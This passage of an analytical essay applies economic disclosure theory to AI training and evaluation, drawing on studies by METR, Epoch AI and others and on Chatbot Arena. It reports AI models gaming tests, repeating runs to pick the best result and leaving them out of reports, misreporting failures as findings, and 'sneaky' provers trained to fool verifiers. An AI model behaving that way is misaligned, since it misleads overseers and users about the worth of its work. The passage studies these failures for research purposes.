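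The chance failures resemble the missing evidence in the Dye model, with q1 at 0.9. The failures lowered the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by about six percentage points. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that people may give too much weight to small probabilities.

They also offer reasons why their participants were more skeptical than the receivers in earlier experiments. A record of past behavior is evidence of a person's character, while the sender's information in the earlier games was random. The record was also easy to interpret, unlike in two experiments by Kamei (2017, 2020), where both players moved at the same time and a player with a record of refusing to cooperate might have been responding to uncooperative partners. In those experiments, being able to hide one's identity or last action did undermine cooperation.

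The results suggest that skeptical observers can improve behavior even when disclosure is voluntary. But the record showed exactly what second players had chosen, so they could not gamble on a lucky result and hide a failure. An experiment to test for that distortion would have to offer a choice like the one between F and G and vary whether participants can withhold the outcome.

*Feedback effects and rational mispricing in markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2025) examined mandatory disclosure in an experimental stock market. A manager could trade one share and, after trading closed, make a costly effort to raise its value. The effort benefited the manager only if they still held the share. In some markets, traders could see whether the manager still held it.

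Disclosing managers' holdings led to more effort. It also let managers profit from short-sighted traders, who bid up the share price when a manager held shares and lowered it when the manager sold. Managers repeatedly sold at a high price and bought back at a low one. Shareholders still gained overall, because the extra effort was worth more to them than they lost in these trades.

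## AI agents rewarded for results that can be checked

Developers often train an AI model by letting it attempt a task many times while a program scores each attempt. For a software repair, the program runs tests on the new code, and for a math problem, it compares the model's answer with the known one. Training then adjusts the model to do more of what scored well. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the reward comes from a check that anyone can repeat rather than a person's opinion of the work.

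The score rarely covers everything people want. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but not that another programmer can read and change the code. Training may therefore favor approaches that score well over more useful ones, much as managers favor projects with publishable results.

### How the theory maps onto training

| In the theory | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Project | The approach the model takes to a task |
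| True outcome (x) | What the work is really worth to the people who want it |
| Observer's belief (b) | The score during training, or a user's opinion of the work afterwards |
| Access to evidence (q1) | The chance that an approach produces a result the checker can score |
| Silence | Giving no answer, or leaving a failed attempt out of a report |
| Weight on the true outcome (α) | How much the reward depends on real quality |

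If the reward depends only on the score, α is 0. A developer can raise α by having experts fully review a random share of the attempts and rewarding those attempts for their real quality.

Suppose a model can fix a bug in two ways. A careful fix is worth 10 and passes the tests 70% of the time, because the tests sometimes reject a good solution that their writer did not foresee. A quick patch is worth 5 and passes 90% of the time. If a pass earns 10 and a failure earns nothing, the patch earns 9 on average and the careful fix earns 7, so training favors the patch. If experts review a share α of the attempts and reward those by their worth instead, the averages become 9 − 4α for the patch and 7 + 3α for the careful fix. The careful fix then earns more if experts review more than two attempts in seven.

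The model in this example cannot hide failures, because the program scores every attempt. The distortion comes from partial evidence, as it did for firms that always publish their earnings. A model can hide failures only when it controls what others see, such as when it runs experiments for several days and then writes a report, or when it is allowed to decline to answer.

The developer of an AI agent that can stay silent can set the reward for silence at any number, which the observer in the disclosure model cannot do. If the agent faces the earlier choice between a certain 4 (project G) and an even chance of 0 or 6 (project F), and each project produces a checkable result half the time, the reward for silence determines which project training favors. When silence earns 4, G earns 4 on average and F earns 4.5, because the agent can show a 6 and withhold a 0. When silence earns nothing, G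 earns 2 on average and F earns 1.5. Training favors G whenever the reward for silence is below 2.

But provability matters more when silence gets no credit, because the average reward is then the chance of a checkable result multiplied by the average outcome. If G produced a checkable result only 30% of the time, its average reward would be 1.2, and training would favor F again.

### Where the comparison breaks down

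Unlike the agent in the theory, a model does not need foresight, because training reinforces any behavior that earned a high reward, regardless of why the model did it. Comparing payoffs still predicts which behavior training favors, but the model may never learn it, since training cannot reinforce an approach the model never tries. A reinforced habit can also appear later in work that nobody scores, where an agent that calculated its payoffs would have no reason to use it.

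A more serious difference is that training has no equivalent of a skeptical observer. A scoring program gives the same reward for silence however common gambles become, until someone changes it. Suppose silence earns 4, and the model chooses between a certain 4 and the earlier long shot, which is worth 5 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. A skeptical observer held the agent to about one such gamble in 8,000 choices. Here the long shot always earns slightly more on average than the certain 4, because the model can stay silent when it fails and still receive 4. If training picked up this small advantage, the model would take the long shot every time, and its work would be worth 0.005 on average instead of 4. The guarantee that an agent with some access to evidence keeps at least half of the first best does not apply here, because its proof requires beliefs that are right on average.

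In the theory, evidence also cannot be fabricated, which is only sometimes true of AI work. A computer-checked proof is nearly impossible to fabricate, because passing the check establishes the theorem as stated. Software tests are weaker evidence because code can pass them without solving the problem, so a model that exploits a gap in the tests is in effect fabricating evidence.

AI agents should be easier to oversee than managers in one respect. They usually leave a record of their commands and results, and often of their written reasoning, so an overseer may be able to use one of the remedies discussed earlier and look at which approach they took. But someone has to read the record and know enough to tell a poor approach from a good one that failed.

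### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared automated test scores with the judgment of software maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which a program grades each solution by running tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, and did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

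Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points.

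Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the problem at all. Both the poor style and the unfixed problems show shortcomings of the tests, which were never meant to measure style but should have caught changes that did not fix the problem.

Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem.

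The comparison doesn't show that the models chose worse approaches because success on tests was easier to prove. Showing that would require comparing two versions of the same model, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for satisfying maintainers. If developers were increasingly training models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, the two scores might move apart over time. The models' scores improved about 10 points a year more slowly under maintainers' review, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

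Some evidence suggests that checkable rewards don't have to crowd out soft qualities. Anthropic's models improved mostly in code quality from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so developers differ in how much they neglect soft qualities.

The maintainers who reviewed the code for METR may have been too harsh, because the models got only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after feedback. They may also have been too lenient, because they overlooked missing tests, which they would normally require. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR warns that later ones might perform differently.

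### Work graded to an employee's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried models on its own work. One round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements like those a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

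The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

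The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. Training on verifiable rewards would produce this pattern, since developers can use it only on tasks whose results they can check. But the pattern could also arise because open-ended tasks are harder, or because the instructions leave out things that Epoch's staff know from experience.

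In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It misinterpreted real results rather than disclosing them selectively, so checking that the data were authentic would not have caught the mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

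Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore differ by 17 points on work that people grade by hand. A buyer who compared only their index scores would miss this difference. Hong did not vary how the models were trained, so the comparison measures what benchmarks leave out, but not how rewards for checkable results affect a model's choices.

### Picking the best of several runs

In the most informative case for the theory, the agents decided both what to try and what to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a new method for training AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, which cost thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to improve on a strong existing method. The test compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently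 published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method made training much slower, and part of its score came from practices outside the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

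Both models' reports made their work look better than it was. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which would sometimes produce a higher score by chance, and the records of their work show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its report mentioned these runs only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that those methods did little or drew on earlier work.

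Picking the best of several runs can make a method look effective when it isn't. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Each score is genuine, so a reader who checks only the best run will find nothing wrong with it. To judge the result, the reader also needs to know how many runs there were.

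Leaving out the other runs is selective reporting, but the reward also affects which project the agent chooses. Computing time used to repeat a run can't be used to test a new idea. Suppose a new idea has a 10% chance of a real gain of 5 points and otherwise does nothing, for an average gain of 0.5. Ten repetitions of a useless method add nothing real but produce an apparent gain of 1.5, so an agent rewarded for the apparent gain does better by repeating the useless method. If readers expect this and subtract 1.5 from every reported gain, an agent that reports a single honest run loses credit it deserves. Stein's manager was in the same position and had to borrow from next year's earnings because investors already assumed the manager would.

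Owen and Bye do not establish that this reasoning drove the models' choices. The models began repeating runs when they were struggling, and may have had no better idea to try. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose or confused.

The training data of two newer models probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but did not acknowledge the source. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique but stopped after several disappointing experiments, although human researchers had already made it work. Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a better approach for one that showed results sooner, but the experiments may also have given it good reason to think its own version was faulty.

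A direct test would vary only what agents can withhold. Two groups of identical agents could get the same task and budget, with one group choosing which runs to report and the other having every run sent to the graders automatically. If the first group spent more of its budget on repeated runs, the difference would measure the effect of being able to hide failures. A separate test could offer agents a better method whose benefits take a long time to measure and a worse one with quick results, and vary only how long the better one takes to measure. In either test, it would matter whether the agents had trained under the reporting rule or only read it in their instructions, because an effect that comes from training might not appear when only the instructions change.

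### What it costs to make answers easy to check

Most of the comparisons so far use models as they are. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead changed the reward and observed how the model's work changed. They used grade-school math problems and models related to GPT-4, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

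Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions from before the training, but slower and less accurate on those from later in training, especially for problems that the model often got wrong.

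The same model changed under the new reward, which is good evidence that rewarding one checkable feature can damage another feature that people care about. Here the final answer is hard information and the clarity of the reasoning is soft. Hiding failures does not explain the change, because the program scored every answer.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to reward clarity as well, using a much smaller model in place of a human reader. They called the larger model the prover and the smaller one the verifier, and trained them in rounds.

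1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover gets instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for *incorrect* solutions that convince it.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so that it learns to resist the latest tricks.

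Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training. But it got only about 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for the model trained on correct answers alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that very small verifiers cannot do the checking, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They may also have chosen poor training settings.

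The researchers also tested the verifiers by training provers only to be convincing, whether the answer was right or wrong. Such a prover is close to an agent with α = 0 facing a fallible checker. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the prover's accuracy below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to this attack until the fourth round. Verifiers a hundredth of its size withstood it after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps they tried. A convincing but wrong solution is false evidence, so these results measure the quality of the checker and don't concern an agent that can only show or withhold the truth.

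Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reduced the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct.

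| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. In the disclosure model's terms, the solver chooses the project without regard to proof, and the translator makes the result provable afterwards. For the same reason, the bias towards provable projects disappeared in the theory when the agent could obtain proof of any project for free.

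Kim and Lee report that the translated solutions became shorter and better organized, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. Their comparison with the older method may also exaggerate the benefit. Their version of the single prover did not reason before writing its proof, which they say could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used small models and simple math, where translating a solution takes little effort. A translator may not help when the best approach to a task produces nothing that a weaker model could check.

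### Adding an opponent

In the disclosure model, a challenger with equal access to evidence can restore the best choice. AI researchers have tried something similar by having two debaters argue for different answers before a judge. According to Kirchner and colleagues, most earlier experiments used questions about a fictional story and arguments made up mainly of verified quotes from it. These quotes fit the theory unusually well because a debater can choose which ones to show but cannot invent them.

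Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges more accurate when the judges had little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters trained only to be persuasive still helped non-expert judges, both people and AI models.

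These experiments measure how well the judge does. The debaters argued assigned sides and did not choose a project, so the experiments can't show whether expecting an opponent would lead an agent to choose a better approach. They do suggest that an opponent can make selective evidence less misleading, and the theory's remedy depends on this.

An AI critic may also be biased. In Hong's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. A critic with this preference might overlook weaknesses in a similar model's work, and so expose too few failures to discourage gambling.

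### Developers who choose which scores to publish

Companies that build AI models are agents too. They choose how to train a model, find out how well it performs, and decide which results to announce. Customers and investors see the announced results but usually not the others.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors to its website type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers combined records of about 2 million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

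"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The ranked version also did not have to be the one customers could use. The operators had not announced the private testing policy, so readers, like the trusting observers discussed earlier, had no reason to suspect that scores had gone unpublished.

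How misleading such a score is depends on why the versions differ. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high. If the versions also differ in real quality, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 28 points above the average, of which 14 points are real improvement and 14 are luck. Basing the published score only on votes collected after the winning version was selected would remove the overstatement and keep the improvement.

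The main argument for private testing is that a developer can discard a poor version and release a better one, while the agent in the disclosure model is stuck with a failed project and can only hide it. Trying widely different versions may therefore be good for users, as long as the votes reflect qualities users care about.

Singh and colleagues accept that developers have valid reasons to test unreleased models, but they object to unequal access and to the withdrawal of scores. In December 2024, after the researchers raised questions, the Arena's operators published a policy committing them to show models to visitors at consistent rates. The researchers say they continued to see large differences. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and their investigation began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than others. Cohere also submitted private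 versions of its own models to measure the benefit of doing so.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. If the versions were equally good, that limit would cut the expected overstatement in the example from about 20 points to 8.5, even if developers could still withhold scores. Publication is also easier to enforce here than for a drug company or a firm with a secret pilot project, because the Arena runs the tests and has every result.

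Withholding scores affects which results are reported, but the prospect of a high ranking may also affect how developers build models. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the Arena's style. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers whose models appear more often collect more of this data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined.

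A developer can therefore rise in the Arena ranking by choosing training data that resembles visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues interpret this as fitting the model to the Arena instead of improving it in general. The win rates alone can't show whether they are right, because visitors' requests may also be typical of what users want. Showing that the ranking distorted developers' choices would require evidence that they gave up quality elsewhere for a better rank.

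Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own test results. For most developers the two matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. Because outsiders can repeat the test on any model they can access, a developer has little to gain from reporting a false score. But a developer can leave a score out. Mistral did not report a GPQA score for its Large model, so Epoch AI had to use another evaluator's figure.
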